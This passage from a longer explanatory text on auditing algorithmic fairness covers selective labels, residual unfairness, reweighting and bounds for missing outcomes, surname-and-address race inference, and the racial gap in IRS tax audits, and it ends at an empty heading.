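A defender of the résumé experiment can accept this point and claim only that the experiment shows how employers respond to a name. An employer who calls Emily and not Lakisha has done something wrong, whatever the correct account of race is. But the experiment cannot show the whole disadvantage that race brings. For example, it cannot show whether Lakisha had the chance to build the same résumé.

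Disparities between the categories are real even though people made the categories, since employers, police and lenders also act on them. But because people made them, the right way to record a person's category depends on the question. An analyst studying whom the police stop needs to know what race officers took a person to be, while one studying inherited wealth needs to know about the person's family. An audit can state who assigned the categories and repeat the calculation with people of mixed background counted in different ways. If the employer above passes under one count and fails under another, the auditor should report both ratios.

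## People and outcomes missing from the data

An auditor can regroup the people in a dataset but cannot analyze people who are missing from it. Outcomes can also be missing, because many institutions learn them only after making a particular decision. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to her, and a court finds out whether a defendant misses a hearing only if it releases him. Computer scientists call such outcomes selective labels. Analysts often calculate metrics that require outcomes using only the people whose outcomes are known.

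Sometimes only the label is missing. A bank may keep a rejected applicant's income and address and lack only a record of repayment. In worse cases the data omit the person entirely. New York police officers filed a report on each pedestrian they stopped, but none on the people they let pass. Demographic parity compares acceptance rates and uses no outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that an analyst can measure it directly when only labels are missing. When whole people are missing, those rates are unreliable too.

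Even counting the missing people can be hard. According to American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated in 2015 that 25.9 million American adults were "credit invisible" (had no credit record) in 2010, but has since cut that number to 13.5 million. NASCUS's *CFPB corrects invisible count as millions struggle to shake credit limbo* (2025) quotes the bureau's explanation that its sample of credit records had left some out, such as those containing only closed accounts or deferred student loans. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) gives newer figures of 7 million adults with no record and 25 million whose records are too thin to produce a score. A lender that learns only from people with scores therefore leaves out about one adult in eight.

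Other people are missing because they never applied. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a firm with such a reputation for rejecting women that few of them apply. The proportion of women among its hires may closely match the proportion among its applicants, but only because its past conduct changed who applies. An analyst should consider at least the target population, meaning everyone a rule will be used on, but for this firm even that may be too narrow.

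### Equal in the data, unequal among applicants

Suppose a bank had 100 creditworthy applicants in each of groups A and B, and lent to all 100 in group A but only 50 in group B. The bank then built a new lending rule and tested it on the people with repayment records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy, with a repayment record | 100 | 50 |
| Accepted by the new rule | 80 | 40 |
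| Acceptance rate in the bank's data | 80% | 80% |
| Creditworthy, but never given a loan | 0 | 50 |
| Accepted by the new rule | 0 | 10 |
| True acceptance rate | 80% | 50% |

The rule satisfies equal opportunity in the data but fails it badly among the applicants, which can happen even when the records contain no errors. Suppose the new rule accepts people with long credit histories and rejects people with short ones. Group B has 50 creditworthy people with long histories and 50 with short ones. Past loan officers lent to 40 of those with long histories but only 10 of those with short ones, so the bank's data on group B consist mostly of people the new rule accepts.

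### Residual unfairness

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, use "residual unfairness" for the gap that remains in the target population after a designer has equalized a metric in the data. In their notation, a person's inclusion variable Z is 1 if the person is in the labelled data, and T is 1 if the rule will be applied to that person. In the example, T is 1 for all 200 creditworthy people, but Z is 1 for only 150.

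For each group, let Δ be the acceptance rate among creditworthy people in the target population minus the rate in the data. Because the designer has made the rates in the data equal, the remaining gap is

Δ_A − Δ_B.

Here Δ_A is 0 and Δ_B is 0.5 − 0.8, or −0.3, so group B ends up 30 percentage points behind.

Kallus and Zhou describe a condition, "disparate benefit of the doubt," under which a group that past decision-makers treated harshly can be harmed again. Suppose past lenders accepted even the less impressive creditworthy applicants from group A but only the most impressive ones from group B. Creditworthy people from group A then have lower scores in the data than in the population, and those from group B have higher scores. If this holds at every possible cut-off, every rule that equalizes opportunity in the data will leave group B no better off than group A, and at least one will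 leave it worse off.

That condition is hard to meet, because a profit-seeking lender will favour high scorers in both groups. Kallus and Zhou therefore prove that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the data overstate the acceptance rate by more for group B than for group A over the range of cut-offs in use. In their simulation of loan applications, every rule that equalized the rate in the data at a level between 58% and 95% disadvantaged the group that past lending had already disadvantaged.

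Which group is harmed depends on how people came to be in the data. Kallus and Zhou took records of credit card customers, removed the tenth with the lowest incomes, and found that rules adjusted on the remaining data would disadvantage younger people over a range of cut-offs. When they removed people by income per dependent instead, the rules would disadvantage older people.

Residual unfairness does not arise if inclusion in the data depends only on group membership. Suppose the loan officers had refused half of group B at random. The data would then contain 25 creditworthy people with long histories and 25 with short ones. The new rule would accept 50% of them, which is also the true rate for all creditworthy people in group B. The bank would see the gap between the groups and could correct it. This crude discrimination makes the gap easiest to correct, but Kallus and Zhou think it is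 rare because selection usually works through proxies such as neighbourhood.

### Reweighting the people who remain

If the bank still has everyone's application, it can let the people with records stand in for those without. Kallus and Zhou give each person with features x and group a the weight

P(T = 1 | x, a) / P(Z = 1 | x, a).

The rule will apply to every applicant, so the weight's numerator is 1 and its denominator is the share of similar applicants who got loans. In group B that share is 0.8 for people with long histories and 0.2 for people with short ones, so the weights are 1.25 and 5. The 40 people in the data whom the rule accepts count as 50, and the 10 it rejects also count as 50. The estimated acceptance rate is 50 out of 100, which is correct.

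The repair relies on two assumptions. The first, which statisticians call "missing at random", is that among people with the same recorded features and group, those with and without a label have the same chance of repaying. It fails if loan officers picked the better risks using information they did not record. Applicants' choices can also break it, for instance if the most reliable ones take a cheaper loan elsewhere. The second assumption, overlap, is that every kind of applicant had some chance of receiving a loan. If no one in group B with a short history had ever received one, the data would contain no labelled person of that kind to give a weight of 5.

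When a court buys a risk score from another county, it has to correct for the fact that the score was built using outcomes only for defendants whom that county released, and for differences between the two counties' defendants. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) corrects for both at once by combining weights with a model of the outcome, even when the new place has recorded no outcomes. The method has to assume that past selection, such as the decision to release a defendant, depended only on recorded features.

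### Stop and frisk in New York

New York's stop, question and frisk policy let police stop people on reasonable suspicion and sometimes search them. Police stopped about 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou trained a model to choose whom to stop, using data on stops where officers suspected the person had an illegal weapon. They adjusted the model so that, in the police data, it targeted the same share of innocent people in every racial group. Then they reweighted the data to match the city's residents by race and precinct.

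| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Equal opportunity: police data | Equal opportunity: city estimate | Equalized odds: police data | Equalized odds: city estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

Both adjusted policies look fair in the police data, but they would burden innocent white residents least. The equalized-odds policy misses 20% of people carrying weapons in every group in the data, but among residents it would miss an estimated 22% of white people carrying weapons and 12% of white Hispanic people carrying them.

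The estimates assume that residents of a given precinct and race are otherwise like the people of that race whom officers stopped there, even in the reasons for suspicion that officers recorded. This cannot be literally true, because officers chose people who seemed suspicious to them. The table is a poor forecast of how many innocent New Yorkers the model would target, but it is better evidence that the rates diverge when each neighbourhood is weighted by its population.

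### What an analyst can recover

Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, ask what an analyst could learn from an unlimited number of such records. They use causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In these graphs, arrows lead to the past decision from whatever the decision-maker relied on, and from the decision to the records, because the decision determines whose records exist.

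Fairness algorithms often require two quantities: the chance of the outcome for a person with given features and group membership, and the mix of features among everyone the rule will apply to.

| How the past decisions were made | Chance of the outcome, given features and group | Mix of features among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| By an algorithm, with all its inputs on record | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
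| By a person whose unrecorded information affects the outcome only through recorded features | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| By a person whose unrecorded information affects the outcome directly | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
| By a person with an algorithm's advice | As for a person alone | Not recoverable |

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Fifty of them come to court with their families, and 20% of these would be arrested again if released. Of the other 50, 60% would be. The judge can see who came with family, but nobody records it. If she releases only the first 50, an analyst using the data will estimate the risk for such a file at 20%, when the true average is 40%. Collecting a million more cases from the same judge would not correct this error. Nor would giving her an algorithm's advice, because she would still know something the analyst does not.

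The last column of the table implies that an analyst needs outside data, such as a full set of applications or a census, to learn who is missing. The conclusions also depend on drawing the arrows correctly. If skill determines test scores, rather than test scores determining performance, the usual estimate in the second row is unreliable.

Goel and colleagues tested how much this matters on two standard datasets, one from the US census and the other ProPublica's COMPAS data. To imitate how a past decision-maker might have screened people out, they deleted from the training data everyone to whom a simple model gave a low chance of the favourable outcome. They left the test data complete. Then they trained several published fairness algorithms. The table gives the gap between groups, in percentage points, for the metric each algorithm was meant to equalize.

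| Metric | Dataset | Gap in the reduced training data | Gap in the complete test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Census | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| False positive rate | COMPAS | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| False negative rate | Census | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| False negative rate | COMPAS | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| Rate of favourable decisions | Census | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Rate of favourable decisions | COMPAS | 2.3 | 26.5 |

Missing people probably do not explain all of the increase, because a model usually does somewhat worse on new data than on its training data. Goel and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with one further algorithm, training it with and without the deletions and testing both versions on the same complete data. The deletions raised the gap in favourable decisions from 7 to 24 points on the census data and from 12 to 23 on COMPAS. They also lowered the impact ratio on COMPAS from 0.83 to 0.74, below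 the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. Another algorithm, however, scored slightly better on the complete test data than on the reduced training data. Because the deletions were artificial, the experiment shows that the problem can be large but not how large it usually is.

One response to missing data is to design decision rules that need only what can be recovered from the available data. For hiring in stages, Goel and colleagues propose that each stage select the most promising people based on the features seen so far, subject to a quota and a fairness condition. This method doesn't use the full distribution of applicants' features, and the stages don't need to share data. On three datasets, it chose suitable people about as precisely as a centralized method that knew the full distribution.

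### When the label is wrong

A well-known case of bias in American health care came from the choice of what to predict, so complete data would not have helped. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes that gave chronically ill people specially trained nurses and extra primary care visits. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but they trained the model to predict spending, a common stand-in for need.

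Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

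In this case the label exists but measures the wrong thing. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but care for one costs $10,000 a year and care for the other, who lives far from a clinic, costs $7,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the second patient lower. Reweighting the data cannot fix this because no one is missing from it, and comparing predicted with actual costs will show no error. A second measure of need, signs of uncontrolled illness, revealed the problem. An auditor who suspects a wrong label should look for another measure of the same thing. If labels are missing instead, the auditor must look for similar people who have them.

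Criminal justice data can have both faults. Detained defendants have no label, and released defendants who commit a crime without being caught have a wrong one. Wrong labels distort some metrics but not others. Suppose that in one group 200 people reoffend and 200 do not, and a score flags 60% of those who reoffend and 20% of those who do not. The police catch half of those who reoffend, regardless of their scores. The score flags 60 of the 100 people recorded as reoffending, so the recorded false negative rate of 40% is correct. But the 100 who were not caught are recorded as not reoffending, which raises the recorded false positive rate from 20% to 33%. Fawkes and colleagues prove that the recorded false negative rate is correct in general if a reoffender's chance of being caught does not depend on the score. This condition fails if the police are more likely to catch people with high scores,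 for example because they patrol the neighbourhoods that the score rates as risky.

A label can also reflect what the institution does after making its decision. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank whose lending rule passes its fairness tests but whose old pricing model charges some groups more interest. Higher rates make repayment harder, so the bank may itself cause the difference in repayment rates between groups that it then uses to justify its lending. Whether a rejected applicant would have repaid therefore depends on the terms she would have been offered.

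### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long used reject inference, which includes using the records of accepted applicants to predict how rejected ones would have behaved. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, tested a version on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9% of them. People from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applicants but 19.7% of those who received funding.

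Nobody knew how the rejected applicants would have behaved, so Coston and colleagues simulated funding decisions and defaults for all applicants. Tests on funded applicants alone understated the disparity in predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions. Imputing outcomes for the rest let the researchers find models with smaller disparities and comparable accuracy. But the simulation depended only on recorded features, which guaranteed that the missing-at-random assumption was true. The experiment therefore shows how imputation can help when that assumption holds, but it did not test whether the assumption held for the bank's real decisions.

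De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when every relevant feature is on record. One reason is a lack of overlap, which occurs when experts always reject a certain kind of case and so leave no labels to learn from. They propose that the analyst fill in a bad outcome for cases that experts consistently reject. This is reasonable when doctors agree that a patient does not need a test, but dangerous when loan officers share a prejudice, because the analyst would then record the prejudice as a fact about the applicants.

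### Lenient judges and random loans

Lenient decision-makers leave fewer outcomes missing than strict ones. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors used this in a 2017 study of bail, in a method called contraction. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 27 are arrested again. A strict judge releases 60 of 100, and 15 are arrested again. The analyst uses the algorithm to remove the 30 defendants with the highest risk scores from the lenient judge's 90. If 18 of those 30 were arrested again, only 9 of the remaining 60 were, compared with 15 for the strict judge, so the algorithm outperforms the strict judge at the same release rate.

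The comparison does not assume that the court recorded everything the judges saw, but it does assume that their caseloads were comparable. It also provides no information about the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. If most of them belong to one group, that group's error rates remain uncertain. Kallus and Zhou note that Lakkaraju and co-authors did not examine whether the resulting rule was fair.

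The most direct remedy is to make some decisions at random. A bank that would reject 1,000 people from group B could lend to 50 of them, chosen by lot. If 30 repay, the bank can estimate that about 60% of the 1,000 would have repaid, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, confirm that random decisions satisfy the missing-at-random assumption by design if the odds depend only on recorded features. Every kind of applicant must also have some chance of each decision.

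The 20 defaults that produce this knowledge harm both the bank and the borrowers, whose credit records suffer. In a bail court, the harm would include crimes by people whom a judge would otherwise have detained. Exploration also has to happen before the audit, so it cannot fill the gaps in a dataset that already exists.

### A range instead of a number

An analyst who accepts none of these assumptions can still calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose the bank in the lending example kept the applications of all 100 people it rejected in group B, and had rejected nobody in group A. The new rule would accept 20 of the 100 and reject 80. If all of the 20 and none of the 80 would have repaid, group B's true acceptance rate among creditworthy people is 60 out of 70, or 86%. If none of the 20 and all of the 80 would have repaid, the rate is 40 out of 130, or 31%. Group A's rate is 80%, so group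 B could be slightly ahead or far behind.

Assumptions weaker than missing at random can narrow the range. If the bank is confident that at most half the people in each set would have repaid, the rate must lie between 44% and 83%. This range still includes 80%, so the bank cannot rule out equal opportunity. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds of this kind for cases where judges or borrowers act on private information.

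Fawkes and colleagues automate such calculations with software. The analyst states how many labels might be wrong or how many people might be missing, and the software searches for the most extreme value of a fairness metric consistent with the data and those limits. They surveyed 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. By their count, 85% have missing people or outcomes, 69% have labels that stand in for something else, and every dataset has at least one of the problems they studied.

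In the worst case, 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people were enough to produce the largest possible gap for a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on census data. Such small faults can matter this much because they may all affect one small set of people. Suppose a bank has data on 950 of 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from group B. It accepts 40 of those 100, including 16 of the 20 who are creditworthy. If the 50 missing people are all creditworthy members of group B whom the bank would reject, the acceptance rate among creditworthy people in that group falls from 80% to 23%, while the group's overall acceptance rate falls only from 40% to 27%.

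Consistent with this, Fawkes and colleagues found across the datasets that demographic parity was the most robust metric, comparisons of error rates were less robust, and predictive parity was the most fragile. That is a reason to trust measurements of demographic parity more, but it does not make demographic parity the right standard. The results are worst cases, calculated without using people's features. An auditor who knows that the missing people resemble those in the data can justify a narrower range, but has to defend that claim.

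### Conclusions that survive any missing outcome

Analysts can sometimes reach a definite answer even when the ranges are wide. In employment law, for example, one question is whether an employer could have used an equally effective test that discriminates less. Liu and colleagues show that an analyst can sometimes prove that a better rule exists without knowing any of the missing outcomes.

One method compares decision rules by their error rates in each group and by demographic parity. The analyst assumes that every missing outcome would have shown the existing rule's decision to be correct. If another rule still does better under that assumption, it does better whatever the missing outcomes are.

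Suppose the two rules disagree about 100 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, and the alternative comes at least as close to demographic parity. Outcomes are known for 80 of the 100, and the alternative is right about 60 of them and the existing rule about the other 20. Even if the existing rule is also right about all 20 missing cases, it is right about only 40 in total, so the alternative makes at least 20 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants in each group. If outcomes were known for only 40 of the 100 and the alternative were right about 30, the existing rule could be right about as many as 70, and the analyst could not tell which rule is more accurate.

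If no alternative passes this test, the existing rule may be among the best available, but the data do not establish this. To get a single estimate, Liu and colleagues must again assume overlap and that outcomes are missing at random. They warn that outcomes may not be missing at random when officials rely on "soft information", such as impressions from an interview.

Their result without that assumption covers demographic parity, which is known despite the missing labels, but not equal opportunity. It also requires some known cases of each outcome among every kind of applicant, which excludes any kind that lenders always reject. Liu and colleagues are still working on applications to real data. The method uses the recorded features of everyone whose outcome is missing, so it cannot help with people who never applied.

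## When group membership or similarity is unknown

The corrections for missing outcomes mostly assume that the analyst knows which group each person belongs to. When this information is missing, as it often is, analysts cannot calculate any group metric directly, not even demographic parity. Individual fairness doesn't require groups, but it does require a similarity measure covering every pair of people, which analysts rarely have.

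People often prefer not to disclose their group. For example, researchers had no record of race for most applicants to pymetrics. Buyl and De Bie (2022) report in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* that, according to practitioners, people hesitate mostly because they do not trust that sharing such data will benefit them. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) write in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that American health plans lack race data on most members, partly because collecting it is expensive and partly because people fear discrimination.

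The law can also prevent the collection of data on group membership. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes how American companies offering credit cards or car loans had to show that they did not discriminate by race, but could ask applicants their race only as a voluntary question for testing compliance. In other cases nobody thinks to ask. Regoli and colleagues imagine a team that carefully checks a hiring tool for bias by gender and nationality. The team's manager then points out that the application form never asked about religion or politics, so they cannot tell whether the tool discriminates on those grounds.

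### Inferring race from a name and an address

Analysts who lack race data often estimate it. The best-known method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods using Bayes' rule:

P(Black | surname, place) = P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black) × P(Black) / (the same product for Black people + the same product for everyone else)

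Suppose 12% of adults are Black. A certain surname belongs to 5 in 1,000 Black adults and 1 in 1,000 others, and a certain neighbourhood is home to 3 in 100,000 Black adults and 1 in 100,000 others. For someone with that surname who lives there, multiplying each group's population share by its surname and neighbourhood rates gives a ratio of 12 × 5 × 3 to 88 × 1 × 1, or 180 to 88. The probability that the person is Black is therefore 180/268, or 67%, compared with 41% from the surname alone.

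Multiplying the terms this way assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false wherever relatives live near one another. Even if the probability is right, an analyst who classifies everyone like this person as Black will be wrong about a third of them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. The case was controversial, partly because studies of mortgage data had found that BISG overstated racial disparities.

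### How wrong guesses distort a gap

Chen and colleagues explain where such errors come from. Thresholding assigns each person to a group if their estimated probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 50%, and drops anyone who cannot be classified. Chen and colleagues instead propose weighting, which counts each person partly in each group. The person above would count as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of an applicant from another group.

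Suppose a rich neighbourhood has 70 loan applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The analyst knows only where each applicant lives. Thresholding at 50% assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poor one to group B. The first two lenders in the table are examples from Chen and colleagues, and the third is an addition. Each gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

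| Lender | Approval in rich area (A, B) | Approval in poor area (A, B) | True gap | Gap by thresholding | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B among neighbours | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours A among neighbours | 80%, 50% | 40%, 10% | 46 | 52 | 21 |

Thresholding exaggerates the first lender's gap because it counts the 30 successful members of group B as members of A, and the 30 unsuccessful members of A as members of B. Weighting gives the correct gap if the lender treats neighbours alike, but it misses any difference in how the lender treats them. This is a serious weakness in an audit. Weighting hides more than half of the third lender's gap, and an auditor would most want to catch that lender because it treats neighbours differently by race.

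Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications for which lenders had recorded the applicant's race. They estimated race from the census tract alone. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5%.

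### A range that may include zero

Kallus and colleagues consider the case where one dataset records decisions and addresses, another records race and addresses, and neither records race and decisions together. They conclude that any single estimate of the racial gap in decisions is spurious unless the analyst can defend strong assumptions. More data of the same kind would not help. They therefore calculate every gap that is compatible with both datasets.

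In the rich neighbourhood, the third lender had 100 applicants, 70 from group A and 30 from group B. It approved 71, so it must have approved at least one member of group B and may have approved all 30. In the poor neighbourhood it approved 19 people, and between 0 and 19 of them could belong to group B. Of the 90 loans in total, between 1 and 49 went to group B's 100 applicants. The gap in approval rates could therefore be anything from 88 points in favour of group A to 8 points in favour of group B.

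If a share p of a neighbourhood belongs to a group and a lender approves a share q of the neighbourhood, the share who are both in the group and approved lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). The range narrows as address better predicts either race or approval. For the first lender, the range is a single point because address alone determines who gets a loan.

In practice, the ranges can be too wide to be useful. Kallus and colleagues tried the method on mortgage applications, using county, income or both to predict race. The ranges always contained the true gap but also included zero, so an auditor could not have told whether there was a disparity. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the ranges were much narrower because genetic data predicted race well, but a bank is unlikely to have such data on its customers.

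### Race and tax audits

Narrower ranges require further assumptions, which an analyst can sometimes check. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) made and checked such assumptions to study audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record taxpayers' race. The team, which included IRS and Treasury economists, used about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people.

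They then estimated the gap in audit rates both by weighting and by fitting a straight line to the relationship between a taxpayer's probability of being Black and the chance of an audit. The second method compared the line's values at 0% and 100%. Suppose half of taxpayers have a 10% probability of being Black and an audit rate of 0.5%, and the other half have a 60% probability and an audit rate of 1%. Weighting gives a gap of about 0.3 percentage points. The line runs from 0.4% to 1.4%, a gap of 1 percentage point.

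Let D be the true gap. Write Y = 1 for an audited taxpayer, B = 1 for a Black taxpayer, and b for the estimated probability. If the probabilities are accurate, then in a large sample

weighted gap = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

line gap = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

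The team checked these conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both covariances were positive. Voter records from six other states gave similar results, although the match rate was much lower.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which is large compared with the overall audit rate of 0.54%. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers, the gap was between 1.96 and 2.90 points. Among everyone else it was about 0.1 to 0.2 points, though the team could not confirm that its upper estimate was a true upper limit for that group.

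The method of Kallus and colleagues, applied to the same data, could not show which group faced more audits. Elzayn and colleagues could, because they had voter records that included race and could use them to justify stronger assumptions. Their result did not depend on treating names and addresses as unrelated, since using location alone gave similar estimates. They also cite a separate working paper that found the disparity among residents of certain subsidized apartments. The evidence for a large gap is therefore strong, though the gap's exact size is uncertain.

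The selection software did not use race, and differences in unpaid tax did not explain the racial gap in audit rates. Much of the gap arose because the main program for auditing EITC claimants targeted wrongly claimed credits rather than the largest total of unpaid tax. The team simulated a program that targeted total unpaid tax, using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to avoid the problem of missing outcomes. This program would have audited Black claimants less often than other claimants. The claimants who owed most tended to have hidden substantial business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Auditing them would have found more unpaid tax, but each audit would have cost more.

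### What the tax agency did

In May 2023, the public radio broadcaster WRVO (2023) reported that the IRS's initial findings supported the conclusion that it audited Black taxpayers at higher rates. The commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency did not and would not consider race when choosing whom to audit. The IRS continued to use inferred race to study past audits.

The IRS division responsible for most EITC audits started 53% fewer of them in fiscal 2024 than in 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's watchdog for the IRS. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned trials of two others. It filled in many missing Social Security numbers for parents, because the gaps, which were more common for Black and Hispanic fathers, had made it harder to confirm that a child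 qualified.

TIGTA found, however, that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity and had no results yet. Fewer audits do not by themselves make selection fairer. If the IRS audits 3% of Black claimants and 1% of others, halving both rates halves the gap in percentage points, but Black claimants are still three times as likely to be audited.

GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, identified another possible cause. The IRS judged its audit selection partly by how often audits changed a tax bill, including those where the taxpayer never replied. IRS officials said Black taxpayers were more likely not to reply. Using these results to plan future audits could therefore direct them towards people who do not answer letters, whether or not their returns are wrong. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, but all remained open after the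 agency's updates of January 2025.

### Protecting the worst-off without knowing who they are

A designer who can't infer groups can try to protect every group above a certain size. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and co-authors proposed using distributionally robust optimization for this. In a simple version, the designer chooses a minimum share of the population, such as a fifth, and trains the model to minimize the average error for the fifth with the largest errors.

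Suppose a speech recognition system has 100 users. It gets 5% of words wrong for 80 of them, 20% for 10 others and 40% for the remaining 10. The average error rate is 10%, but for the worst-off 20 users it is 30%. No group of 20 or more users, however anyone defines it, can have an average above 30%. A second system that gets 12% of words wrong for everyone is worse on average, but it lowers this maximum to 12%, so the designer would choose it.

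The ceiling does not guarantee equal error rates. Under the first system, one group of 20 could have an error rate of 30% and another 5%, while a group of ten could have 40%. The method also cannot show whether the worst-off users share a race or an accent, so it cannot show whether anyone has suffered discrimination.

The method also depends on what the designer counts as an error. A bank's largest errors may come from borrowers who defaulted when it expected them to repay, and reducing those errors protects the bank. If some labels are wrong at random, the people with wrong labels may appear to be the worst-off, and training will push the model to fit those mistakes. The method also doesn't help when the label measures the wrong thing, as health spending did when it was used to measure medical need.

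### Asking about similarity

Individual fairness requires a similarity measure that covers every pair of people. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. Credit scores are a simpler measure, but they may reflect past discrimination. Buyl and De Bie argue that a reliable test of similarity would be enough to build a fair classifier, so finding the test is as hard as the original problem. This is slightly too strong, since knowing that two people are alike does not tell a bank whether to lend to either. But if the bank had a few agreed decisions, it could apply them to everyone similar.

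Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, who also co-wrote the paper on multicalibration, ask for much less. A panel of experts judges how similar two people are for a random sample of pairs. The judgments may be noisy, provided they are right on average. The designer also specifies a large collection of comparisons, each of which is a set of pairs, such as all pairs made up of one renter and one homeowner with the same income. Write f(x) for the model's score for person x and d(x, x′) for the true distance between two people. The model satisfies metric multifairness if, for every comparison S in the collection,

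average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. If the renters and homeowners are 0.05 apart on average and τ is 0.01, their scores may differ by at most 0.06 on average. The training algorithm repeatedly checks for a comparison that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it adjusts the model to reduce the violation, and otherwise it adjusts the model to make it more accurate.

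The number of pairs the panel must judge grows only slowly with the size of the collection, as with multicalibration, and does not depend on how complicated the true similarity measure is. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and halving the size of the smallest comparison roughly doubles it.

The guarantee covers only averages, so two equally qualified people can still get very different scores if other pairs in the comparison get similar ones. When most people in a comparison are nearly identical, though, the guarantee extends to many individual pairs. For example, if the average distance is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, then for at least 70% of pairs, the difference in scores is no more than 0.1 above what strict individual fairness would allow.

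The collection of comparisons must also be detailed. Suppose it includes only a comparison between two whole racial groups, one of which has better credit on average. Kim and colleagues point out that a model could then score unqualified members of the group with better credit above qualified members of the other without breaking the rule. So, as with multicalibration, someone still has to decide which comparisons matter.

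### Whether similar treatment is fairness

Even a complete and accurate similarity measure would not settle what fairness is. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), Fleisher argues that individual fairness cannot serve as a definition of fairness. One reason, which de Raaij also noted, is that treating everyone identically satisfies the condition. Another is that a measure learned from people's judgments may reflect their unconscious biases. If the panel of experts consistently underrates applicants from one school, for example, a model can match the panel's judgments perfectly and still be unfair.

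Fleisher also objects that someone must make moral judgments before calling two people similar. Deciding whether an employment gap for childcare makes two applicants different requires a view of what is fair, so the definition assumes part of what it is supposed to explain. Finally, some values may have no common scale. If one candidate for a teaching job knows more mathematics and another is kinder to struggling pupils, there may be no correct number for the distance between them.

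The third objection is the most damaging to individual fairness as a definition, because better data cannot resolve it. It is less damaging to individual fairness as a method, because a panel can often agree that two applicants are alike without having a theory of fairness, and an employer that treats them very differently owes them an explanation. Fleisher therefore keeps individual fairness as one tool among several.

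### Privacy against measurement

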